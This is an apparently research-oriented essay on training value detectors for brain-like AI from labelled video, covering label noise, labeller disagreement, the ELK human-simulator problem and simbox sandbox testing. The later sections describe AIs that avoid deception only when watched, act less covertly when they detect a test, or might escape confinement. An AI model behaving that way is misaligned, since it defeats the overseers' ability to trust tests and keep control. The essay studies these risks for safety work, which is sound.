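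The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to all of them changes nothing. That is a problem for a value detector because valence can be positive or negative. From rankings alone, an AI could learn that a small cruelty is better than a large one without learning that both are bad. A few yes-or-no labels could set the zero point.

Rankings also give little information about how much better one situation is than another. RoBERTa-large, one of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained, put 79.5% of the test pairs in the right order. But it scored winning $101,000 (14.9) below winning $100,000 (15.2), and it rated "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident. The model is small by today's standards, and a newer one would probably avoid these particular mistakes. But a planner searches for whatever gets the highest score, so it would tend to find errors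 like these more often than a test of ordinary pairs does.

### One verdict or several

If each label is a single overall verdict, the labeller has to weigh the competing considerations. The best-known system trained this way is Delphi, a language model presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. A user types in a situation and gets a short verdict. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is OK, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

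The verdicts depend on context, but they don't show how. "OK" could mean that the child's life outweighed the bear's, or that the model gave the bear no weight once the sentence mentioned saving a child. Some of Delphi's mistakes suggest that a justifying phrase can be enough to win its approval. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes several from the Delphi paper. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but doing it "if others don't see it" okay, and it accepted genocide "if it creates jobs".

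Separate labels for harm, honesty and kindness would let the designers see which score had changed, though they wouldn't guarantee better answers. If mentioning jobs lowered the harm score for genocide, the harm detector would plainly be faulty, whereas a change in an overall verdict might result from legitimate weighing.

ETHICS covers justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, but it uses different scenarios for each, so it rarely shows how one act rates on several of them. *EALM* (2023) moves towards this with MP-ETHICS, a dataset whose examples have a column for each of the five. Social Chemistry 101 goes further and breaks each rule down along 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much social pressure surrounds it and how many people would probably agree. Forbes and colleagues found that people feel strong pressure about some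 actions they consider morally neutral, and little pressure about others they consider good or bad. A detector trained on a single overall verdict could therefore easily fail to distinguish actions that are wrong from those that are socially discouraged.

Labelling three qualities takes more work because each needs its own judgement. Labellers may also let one answer influence the next, so that someone they like gets high marks for everything. Somebody still has to decide how to combine the scores.

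### A nurse's comforting untruth

Suppose the AI watches a 30-second clip set in a hospital. A colleague tells a nurse that an elderly patient's son has not phoned. The patient then asks the nurse whether he has. "He rang this morning," the nurse says, "and he sends his love." For the rest of the clip she sits and holds the patient's hand.

One possible instruction sheet, the verdict sheet, reads: "Watch the whole clip. Did the nurse behave well? Answer yes or no." Another, the three-score sheet, reads: "For each moment, give a score from 0 to 1 for kindness, dishonesty and harm. Count it as dishonest if someone tries to make another person believe something false, whatever the reason."

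A labeller with the verdict sheet answers yes, which gives a label of 1. The designers have to decide when the AI should receive this label. If it arrives only at the end, the AI is thinking about the hand-holding, and the detector learns nothing about the lie. Suppose instead that the label applies to both the lie and the hand-holding. The features "comforting" and "saying something false" are both active during the lie, but only "comforting" is active during the hand-holding. If all weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.25, the lie raises both weights to 0.25. The hand-holding then raises the weight for "comforting" to about 0.44.

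A labeller with the three-score sheet gives 1 for kindness at both moments, so the kindness detector ends up with the same weights. For dishonesty, the labeller gives 1 during the lie and 0 during the hand-holding. The lie again raises both weights to 0.25, but the hand-holding lowers "comforting" to about 0.19. If the AI watches the clip many times, the weights settle as follows:

| Detector | Weight on "comforting" | Weight on "saying something false" |
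|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour (verdict sheet) | 1 | 0 |
| Kindness (three-score sheet) | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonesty (three-score sheet) | 0 | 1 |

With the verdict sheet, the AI learns from this clip that comforting people is good and that lying makes no difference. It would fully approve of a plan to comfort its supervisor with a false report. With the three-score sheet, the same plan would score 1 for kindness and 1 for dishonesty, so the designers could still make the AI reject it.

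A stricter labeller might answer no on the verdict sheet. If the detector had already learned to give "comforting" a weight of 1, a label of 0 for both moments would cut that weight to about 0.56 in one viewing, and the AI would start to value holding patients' hands less because a nurse told a lie.

The three-score sheet should state whether the dishonesty score measures how clearly the nurse is lying or how much the lie matters. If it measures how much the lie matters, labellers will go back to weighing her motives. The sheet should also state whether the harm score includes harm that is likely to happen later, because the patient is calm when the clip ends but may be hurt when she learns the truth. No instructions can help if the AI's world-model does not keep track of what the nurse knows, because it would then represent the lie in the same way as true good news and have no suitable concept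 to attach the dishonesty label to.

### What the existing collections offer

| Collection | Size | Labellers | Best model result in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | Crowd workers in the US, Canada and Britain, plus Reddit voters for the longer stories | 71% on average, 48% on a harder test (2020) |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules on 104,000 situations | 137 crowd workers, 94% of whom had spent at least ten years in the US | 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on the attribute (2020) |
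| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgements | Crowd workers | 92.8% for Delphi, 60.2% for GPT-3 |
| EgoNormia | 1,853 questions on 1,077 clips | Two validators per question, all annotators from the US | 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92.4% for humans (2025) |

The scores use different measures, so they are not comparable across rows, and most are for models several generations old. The labels matter more here than the scores.

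Most of these labels are on short texts, which an AI can only use once it can read. The texts are also mainly about strangers at a moment of trouble. Of the 104,000 situations in Social Chemistry 101, about 62,000 are titles of Reddit posts in which people confess to something or ask whether they were in the wrong, and another 12,000 are headlines from an advice column. The remaining 30,000 are sentences from short everyday stories, and only these are likely to show much ordinary decency. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations have few rules, and that most of these situations have rules supporting only one side. It added rules with the opposite judgement until every situation had five.

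Railton describes infants who spend many months watching the people around them and decide whom to learn from by how those people deal with others. A labelled television series would be closer to this than a set of Reddit titles, because viewers get to know the characters and remember their promises.

The text collections also tend to leave out hard cases, and ETHICS does so by design. For commonsense morality, five workers relabelled each short scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. For the long Reddit stories, they required 95% agreement among at least 100 votes. The nurse's case would probably have been left out of the main dataset. Excluding disputed cases is sensible for a test, which needs right answers, and the paper describes ETHICS as large enough to test a model's understanding but too small to teach it ethics. But a detector trained on ETHICS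 would get few examples in which kindness and honesty conflict, and anyone building a larger collection would have to decide what to do when labellers disagree.

EgoNormia has the most suitable form, since it uses video from the point of view of someone about to act and deliberately includes conflicts between norms. But it is tiny, and language models wrote most of the candidate answers before people checked them. Its seven categories of norm include safety, privacy and politeness, but not honesty. The models in the experiment were given still frames without sound, so they would have missed the nurse's lie.

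In EgoNormia, Rezaei and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2% by giving it the five most relevant labelled examples before each question. Random examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing situations similar to the new one. GPT-4o read the examples in its prompt, whereas a value detector would have to learn from them by changing its weights. The result is still encouraging for the scheme, and it suggests that designers should pick situations close to the AI's future work. That would mean commissioning new labelled video and keeping the text collections mainly for testing.

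## Wrong labels and labellers who disagree

Suppose three labellers watch a clip in which a man tells his neighbour he has no idea who scratched her car. Two label it honest and one labels it deceptive. The third labeller may have pressed the wrong key. Or the man may be keeping a suspicion to himself, and the labellers disagree about whether that counts as deception. Or he may be lying so well that only one labeller noticed, in which case hiring more labellers would mostly add wrong labels.

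Averaging over many labels corrects accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key, but it hides disagreements about values and doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) object that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise. In labels of how pairs of sentences relate, they found separate effects from difficult items, biased labellers and momentary noise. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from statistics and from ordinary classifiers of text and images. The argument about labellers who are all fooled in the same way is theoretical.

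### Random slips

Let p be the probability that a certain kind of scene really is deceptive. Labellers miss a share a of the deceptive scenes and wrongly flag a share b of the others. A scene can get the label 1 because it is deceptive and they catch it, or because it is honest and they flag it anyway, so its average label is

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which a and b can differ from scene to scene. The formula matters because a value detector learns to output the average label. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.03, a detector that learns perfectly will output 0.03 for plainly honest scenes and 0.90 for plainly deceptive ones. The range of scores is 13% narrower, but a scene that is more likely to be deceptive still gets a higher score as long as a + b is less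 than 1. If a + b equals 1, every scene gets the same average label, so the detector can't learn to tell honest scenes from deceptive ones.

Designers who know a and b can undo the shrinkage by computing p = (average label − b)/(1 − a − b). If they don't, any cut-off they set may be wrong. Suppose labellers mislabel 20% of deceptive plans and 20% of honest ones, and the designers want to block every plan with more than a 10% chance of being deceptive. The right cut-off for the detector's output is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. A cut-off of 0.1 would block everything, because even an honest plan scores 0.2. When the two error rates are equal, only a cut-off of 0.5 needs no adjustment.

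Noise also magnifies mistakes in learning. Menon and colleagues show that, for equal error rates of at most f, a classifier's excess error on the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2f) times its excess error on the noisy ones. That factor is 1.25 when f is 10% and 10 when f is 45%.

The ranking is less reliable when the error rates depend on the scene. Menon and colleagues prove that it still holds if labellers err most on borderline cases, as tired or hurried people seem to do, and some other conditions are met. But if labellers flag half of the honest people who look nervous and only 40% of the liars who are charming, the detector will score the nervous honest people 0.5 and the charming liars 0.4, wrongly ranking the honest people as more deceitful.

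### Rare events

Most of what people do on video is not deceptive. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 clips contain deception, and labellers catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 3% of the other 9,800.

| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 flagged clips, or 38%, are deceptive, although the labellers were right about 97% of the time. The false flags outnumber the true ones because far more clips are honest than deceptive.

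How much harm the wrong labels do depends on how the designers use them. A detector trained on all 10,000 clips can still work if the false flags are scattered at random, since honest scenes will still have an average label of 0.03. The harm would be greater if someone applied Byrnes's concept-editing plan to the concept of deception and recorded which neurons were active during the flagged clips, because most of the recording would come from honest scenes. The detector would also be less accurate if the 294 wrongly flagged clips had something in common, such as awkward pauses.

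Having new labellers check the 474 flagged clips helps a great deal. If they have the same error rates as the first group, they will keep about 162 of the deceptive clips and 9 of the honest ones, so 95% of the remaining clips will be deceptive. However, the two checks together will miss about 38 of the 200 deceptive clips. The calculation assumes that the two groups make mistakes independently. If awkward pauses mislead both groups, the second check will help little.

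Checking only the flagged clips cannot find the 20 deceptions that labellers missed at the start. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes this point about a classifier that sorted job advertisements into remote and office work. In a random sample of 1,000 advertisements, it flagged 26 as remote, and nine of those were wrong. The false-positive rate was 0.9%, but about a third of the flags were mistakes. The misses could be many times more numerous, and someone would have to read the unflagged advertisements to find out. Finding missed deceptions in the clips would take watching about 476 unflagged clips for each one.

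### How many labels are wrong

An overall error rate of around 3% is realistic even for simple labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test data of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. It used confident learning, in which a model predicts the label of each example without having trained on it, and flags those where its prediction conflicts most strongly with the given label. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

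The workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors on average. The average error rate across the ten collections was therefore at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Experts then spent over a minute on each photograph in a sample from ImageNet, compared with the crowd workers' five seconds. They rejected 16% of the labels that the method had not flagged, which suggests that closer to 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. But in more than half of those cases, the experts thought that both the given label and another one applied. The problem there was a format that allowed only one answer, rather than a mistake by the labeller. Asking for a single verdict on the nurse's comforting lie creates the same problem.

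Newer methods are good at deciding which labels people should recheck. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical method from exam design to the answers of 114 models. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Tests can overstate how well such methods work if researchers create the errors by flipping labels at random. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports how often its method separated a wrong label from a right one on the CIFAR-100 photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.99 for random flips and 0.91 for errors that people had made.

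### Disagreement about values

People agree much less about emotions and insults than about photographs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) quotes agreement of 27% for a well-known collection of emotion labels and 46% for one of hate speech, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 100% is perfect. Not all of this disagreement comes from carelessness. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), two student assistants and three experts, all with the same detailed instructions, judged whether each of 150 texts was moralising. The students judged 23–24% of the texts moralising, and the experts 38% on average. Random slips would be a poor explanation for this gap, because the two students' rates were so close. The experts apparently said yes more often because the project's definition was broader than the everyday one and they knew it better.

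Scoring kindness and honesty separately, as with the nurse, can remove some disagreement. The usual solution for the rest is a majority vote, but this can make labels inconsistent when different people label different clips. If 60% of the pool approve of an act and three people label each clip, the majority will disapprove on about 35% of clips showing that act. Some almost identical clips would therefore get opposite labels, even if every labeller were consistent.

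Majority voting also discards minority opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of work on labelling, says that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. A more refined approach estimates each labeller's reliability and gives reliable labellers more weight. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) does this with 128,454 moral judgements that 23 trained people made about tweets. This is sensible when dissenters are careless, but it may also rate people as unreliable because they hold an unusual moral view.

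The alternative is to predict each labeller's answer and then take a majority vote of the predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with a language model trained on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels for most posts. The model had shared layers and a separate output for each person. It scored 59.5 out of 100 at predicting the actual majority label, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels, and took 22 minutes to train instead of 21. Training a separate model for each person produced a lower score, 53.5, because some people had labelled too few posts.

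The model with separate outputs did better on only two of six emotions, or on four once Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed labellers with fewer than about a thousand labels. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The model had a clearer advantage in predicting where people would disagree. For hate speech, the spread among its 18 outputs was on average more than three times as large when it mispredicted the majority label as when it predicted it correctly. A value detector with separate outputs could ask a human when the spread is wide.

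*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer decide whose opinions count. Its model also learns to predict each labeller. The designer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain ethnic mix, and the system repeatedly draws labellers who fit, predicts their verdicts on a new comment and combines them. When 18 online moderators composed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, they chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied. Their juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

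Gordon and colleagues found that modelling individuals also gave better group verdicts, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41, but later work leaves some doubt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, got competitive results by asking large language models to predict each labeller's judgements from examples and then pooling the predictions. But *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which applies the idea to moral judgements of texts, reports better predictions for individuals and poor ones for the group. That result deserves some weight because a value detector needs moral judgement.

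For a brain-like AI, the strongest argument for separate outputs is that the designers could change the jury later without relabelling everything. They would still have to choose a jury, because the AI's valence for a thought is a single number. No jury could include people who never labelled anything. Labellers from small groups would also tend to have the fewest labels, so their outputs would tend to be the least accurate.

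### When the errors all point the same way

In the example of the 10,000 clips, labellers missed 20 of the 200 deceptive ones. If they missed them at random, every kind of lie would have an average label of 0.9, and the detector would learn to recognise them all. If the 20 were instead the most skilful lies, which fool everyone, the miss rate would still be 10%, but the detector would learn to output 1 for clumsy lies and 0 for skilful ones. Ten times as many labels would only make it more confident in those outputs.

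More capable learners can be more vulnerable to wrong labels, because a learner that can pick up subtle patterns can also pick up the patterns in people's mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in the collections they studied were mostly systematic. They tested 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose wrong labels could be corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the wrong labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The method may explain part of this reversal, because a network related to ResNet-18 had proposed the corrections that the crowd workers approved.

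Software is unlikely to find such errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) is an audit of 400,000 document labels. Nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, and labellers made the same mistakes throughout. Confident learning and two similar methods check each label against the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. The model had learned the wrong convention and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the auditors had to rely on human review, which doesn't help if the reviewers are fooled too.

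### Reporting the truth or simulating the judge

The best-known version of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted videos, and the AI chooses actions that lead to videos they approve of. In some of those videos, the diamond looks safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to have predicted the video, and the problem is how to extract that information.

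Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer. It could learn to do this in two ways:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

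Both give the same answers on easy cases, so the training data doesn't determine which one the reporter becomes. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

In a brain-like AI, the world-model corresponds to the predictor and the value detector to the reporter. Just as a kindness detector could respond to looking kind, a deception detector could put its weight on "this person is lying" or on "an onlooker would think this person is lying". The second is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label without being what the label means. If liars fool the labellers in 5 clips out of 1,000, a detector for real lying disagrees with 5 labels and a detector for apparent lying disagrees with none. Training would favour the detector for apparent lying, and the AI might then dislike deception only when it expected someone to notice. (Labels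 on the AI's own acts would have a similar flaw, since people would mark only the lies they caught.)

Yudkowsky described much the same problem in an earlier essay, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. He concentrated on labelling mistakes and argued that the best possible predictor of the labels would always model the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error helps the simulator, but they worry more about the tie, because training might arrive at the simulator even with perfect labels.

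### Attempts to separate the two

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one side proposes a method for training the reporter and the other looks for any conceivable case where the method would fail.

The first proposal is to take the labels from someone who knows what happened. One person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and supplies the labels. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets answers wrong when the watcher is fooled. Film-makers could do this for value detectors quite easily, because whoever writes a scene knows which characters are lying, even if the audience doesn't.

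The objection is that the reporter could simulate a much better watcher, one who checks for every trick a human could think of. It would pass every test people could stage, but would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. This would still be a real improvement for a value detector, because the AI would dislike any deception that the most thorough human investigator could uncover, which includes nearly all the lies people tell. Whether that is enough depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed ours.

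Two further proposals are meant to improve the human judges. AI assistants could teach people what the predictor has learned, but a learning algorithm may learn facts far more efficiently than anyone can explain them. Or people could adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions, but that model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, and then nobody could use it to label one.

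The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows, so they should vary less. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

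Christiano and colleagues defend rejecting a method over a single contrived failure. They argue that a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with no time left to find another. They claim only that nobody has ruled out their counterexamples, not that the counterexamples are likely.

They are more hopeful about labelling mistakes. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They also suggest training a second AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people withhold judgement when they are unsure. This would help with labelling video, where labellers who avoid hindsight will mark a well-hidden lie as honest, the label that favours a simulator. Labellers could instead leave such moments blank and label the deception once the film shows it.

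Christiano and colleagues also suggest relabelling or discarding the few examples that most influence the result, and finding ways to learn from less data. If a direct translator needed only 10,000 examples, they say, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. At the 3.3% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues measured, 10,000 labels would contain about 330 errors. Many of those might be random slips, which a simulator can't copy, but labellers would still have to be far more careful than they were with photographs.

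If they were given a powerful AI tomorrow, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters, using different labellers and methods, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that gives an alarming answer no human would have given is probably not simulating a human. They think this approach could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but expect it to fail for large models that have learned to run their own searches or optimisation. A brain-like AI could well be such a model, because it learns what to think about next.

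## Building the sandbox and ordering the lessons

The order of the lessons can decide whether a detector responds to honesty or to the appearance of honesty, even if every label is correct. Suppose the AI has a concept of "seems honest to the listener" but doesn't yet have one of "is honest". People show it clips of honest characters, all labelled 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight on "seems honest" rises to 0.25, then to 0.44, and eventually to about 1. Later the AI forms a concept of honesty itself, which is active in the same clips. But the detector already outputs 1, so the error is zero and the new concept gets no weight. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals and call it blocking.

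If the labels had started after both concepts had formed, the two weights would have risen together and settled at 0.5 each. A polished lie, which seems honest but isn't, would then score 0.5 instead of 1. Neither detector is good enough without contrast cases, which are clips where only one of the two concepts is present, but the detector that started late needs less correction.

That is a reason to wait, but the labels still have to come during the gap Byrnes hopes for, before the AI can resist them. The arguments about this gap and about closed worlds that might widen it are theoretical. The evidence on the order of lessons comes from experiments on ordinary neural networks.

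### A gap that may not open

Byrnes makes two suggestions for the gap. The first is to have the AI only watch and predict at first, so that it can build up concepts without any practice at pursuing plans. The second is to confine it, which limits the damage if it starts to resist earlier than expected. To know when the right moment has come, the designers would also need one test for whether the concept exists and another for whether the AI understands its own situation. Unfortunately, the AI could reach that understanding quite early, because if it learns from YouTube, it will eventually watch a video about how people train AIs.

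By 2026 Byrnes doubted that good motives would come first. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AI that wants the approval of a man called Hugh. If the AI learned to win approval by decent means before sneaky ones, the designers could stop the updates in between and lock in the decent motive. But Hugh expresses approval every time he approves, and only some of those occasions involve honesty. Byrnes also expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because the impression an AI makes affects the other person's immediate reaction, which is what a predictive learner is trying to predict. Honesty isn't a simpler concept either, since both require a model of what the other person believes.

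This argument is about an AI in conversation with someone whose approval it wants, and it applies less clearly to an AI that watches films. Knowing whether the listener believes the speaker helps to predict the next second of a scene, while knowing whether the speaker is lying helps to predict the next hour, because lies in stories tend to be discovered. An AI that watched whole series might therefore form a concept of lying sooner than one that watched 30-second clips, provided it could learn over such long stretches. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to start with long stories and show short clips later.

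Designers might get more than one attempt. In the scenario Byrnes is planning for, a research group already has a powerful brain-like AI, and training a new one from scratch takes little computing power. A group that labelled too late could discard the AI and start again with earlier labels. But he also assumes other groups would build the same kind of AI within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months, so there would be little time for restarts.

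### Cannell's simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell, who also expects advanced AI to resemble the brain, proposes doing the restarts inside a simulation. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), he describes closed virtual worlds that he calls simboxes. AI agents grow up in them, cooperate, compete and die without learning that anything exists outside. Designers watch how the agents treat each other, improve the design and run it again. Only a design that has done well gets a training run in the real world.

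The first worlds could be simple text adventures, in which a language model describes what each agent sees and the agents type what they want to do. A later one might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be detailed fantasy worlds. Cannell wants magic to replace technology in these worlds. Agents would have practical reasons to work out how the magic functions, and their attempts would show how inventive they are. The designers could also include spells equivalent to nuclear weapons without teaching the agents physics.

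To measure altruism, designers would steer agents into situations where the best choice for the agent is bad for others. Panels of human judges would score what the agent did, and the designers could train simpler AIs to predict those scores and grade many more cases. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The designers would never train the agents on the judges' verdicts, so no agent could learn to please the judges.

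The stakes would rise with the agents' abilities. In the last test, an agent that has won enough power to control its world must choose between sacrificing its own life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, and ruling alone forever. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and asking them which winner's world they would rather live in.

Cannell doesn't expect young agents to score well. His design starts them off with a selfish drive for empowerment, roughly the ability to bring about many different futures, because he thinks an AI needs something like this to learn at all. As an agent gets better at modelling others, a further mechanism connects what they want to its own motives. He therefore expects an agent's scores to fluctuate as it grows up, so a good score at one age would mean little. He points out that the most altruistic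 adults may once have been selfish children.

Designers could use such a world to test the labelling scheme, although Cannell's own agents don't learn from human labels. They would label scenes inside the world, train detectors on them, connect the detectors to valence and see how the agent behaved when given power. They could then reuse the lesson plan, including which lessons to give, how many and in what order, for another AI. They couldn't reuse the detectors, since a new AI would represent the same concepts by different patterns of activity.

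### Cost, missing people and hidden knowledge

Cannell thinks his method would be cheap. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design, they can do all of them in simboxes and then do one more in the real world. To estimate the cost of the extra run, he assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, to grow up. That comes to 10²⁵ operations, which he estimates would take one graphics chip about 300 years and cost less than $10 million.

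One commenter objected that this leaves out the effort of producing the training data. Developers can train today's models quickly because people have already written the internet. A sealed world can't use that material, so it would need its own culture, and producing one might be more like simulating a civilisation than training an agent. Cannell replied that writers and language models could supply the history and books of an earlier age, and that running the world would take little compute compared with running the agents. He expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which many copies could gather in parallel and share.

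His calculation also assumes that developers would train their AIs in invented worlds anyway, as they often did with game-playing systems. The labelled-video scheme relies on footage of modern life, so anyone who used it would also have to pay for all the simulated runs and a second set of labelled scenes from the invented world.

A reviewer of the proposal worried that a village of agents might be too small to show how an AI treats outsiders, even if it could expose a psychopath. The reviewer also worried that a world with few resources might make an AI seem less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell answered that games already fill huge landscapes with simple characters easily. Such characters make a world look large, but they help less with the first concern, because testing how an AI treats outsiders requires outsiders who have something to lose.

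The worlds would also mostly lack people. Another commenter asked whether real humans would take part, since a dangerous AI could influence them if they did, but would otherwise first meet humans after its release. Cannell thought people might help at the beginning but weren't essential, because his agents should learn to serve the values of any agent they met, including humans. The commenter doubted that "agent" is such a simple category, because an animatronic robot can seem very much alive, yet an AI would be wrong to try to empower one. The problem is harder with human labels, because much of what people call kind depends on human bodies and human lives, and an AI could learn about sharing magic potions without learning how to sit with a dying patient.

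The most serious dispute is about the knowledge that a simbox hides. Cannell is confident that agents won't escape, because they will lack even the words for computation and simulation. He compares them to a genius born in a village in 400 BCE, who might at best have become another Plato. Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), accepts that ignorance is good for containment but calls it terrible for testing. Any difference between the box and reality could lead the same training to produce a good AI in one and a bad AI in the other. Learning about computation is a large difference, and he thinks testing its effects inside a box is risky.

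Cannell replied that people born in AD 2000 don't seem much less decent than people born in AD 0, and that a sound method should still work after such a mild change. But both groups had human bodies and roughly human powers. An AI that learns about computation also learns that someone could copy it, edit it or switch it off, which is a much larger change in what it knows about itself.

Self-improvement is hard to simulate for a similar reason. A commenter imagined an agent brewing a potion that doubled its intelligence, but the designers couldn't give the agent a better learning algorithm unless they had already invented one. Cannell replied that brains are close to the limit of efficiency, so there is little room for such leaps, and that designers could upgrade agents partway through a run if they found a better algorithm. If he is wrong about the limit, the agents would face the real choice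 at a different level of ability from the one at which they passed their tests.

Despite all this, Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants people to start building secure, easy-to-use software for it now. He thinks its value depends on what the designers already understand. Designers with good reasons to expect an AI to be safe can use the simbox to check those reasons and look for the failures they fear most. But if they just adjust the design until it passes, they can't tell whether the AI will still behave well once the world changes. Cannell replied that deep learning made most of its progress by tinkering, and that theory is ideal but one mostly settles for tinkering. Tinkering also lets the judges' scores shape the agents indirectly, because designers who keep whatever scores well are selecting for agents that satisfy judges.

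### Pupils who know it is a test

Cannell's agents might behave well because they think someone is watching, even if they have never heard of computers. If they believe in gods who reward kindness after death, they will have a selfish reason to be kind, and the test will show nothing about their motives. He considers this a bigger danger than escape. He would design worlds whose religions have no afterlife, or have an afterlife that rewards something unrelated to kindness. He admits that this looks hard, because belief in divine judgement has appeared repeatedly in history. His main exceptions are some Greek philosophers and Confucianism.

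Language models, by contrast, have read about AI testing. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, but not as well as the human comparison group. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. A good result in a sandbox can therefore overstate how well a model will behave elsewhere.

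Any brain-like AI that learned from modern video would probably be in the same position. It would be very hard to raise an AI on footage of real human life without it learning that AIs exist. Designers could remove videos about AI, but not every passing remark about robots, cameras or computers. The rehearsal in a simbox and the final training would then have different weaknesses, because the AI in the simbox wouldn't know enough about people and the one in final training would know too much about tests.

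The developing AI would also have to know which of its experiences were real. If it took films for reality, it might learn that people who die in one programme turn up healthy in another. If it wanted people to flourish, it might be satisfied with videos of happy families. It also has to understand that an actor who plays a liar isn't deceiving anyone, although the character is. Byrnes worries that teaching the AI this distinction might require training it in a robot body, which would put its developers at a disadvantage. If the AI instead treated every labelled scene as something that only happens in videos, it could have excellent detectors that don't activate when it makes its own plans.

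### Experiments on order and timing

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) tested the idea that learners should start with easy material. In one experiment, neural networks learned to tell apart pictures of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some networks trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full variety. They classified new pictures more accurately than networks that had trained on the full variety throughout.

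Later work found this benefit only under some conditions. For *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained a very large number of image classifiers on examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random. In ordinary training, the order made almost no difference. Starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or many of the labels were wrong. Value detectors would probably meet both conditions, since labels are expensive and people make mistakes. But the wrong labels in that study were random. If skilful lies fool all the labellers, an easy-first order could make matters worse, because the detector would learn to recognise only clumsy lies before it was trained on any others.

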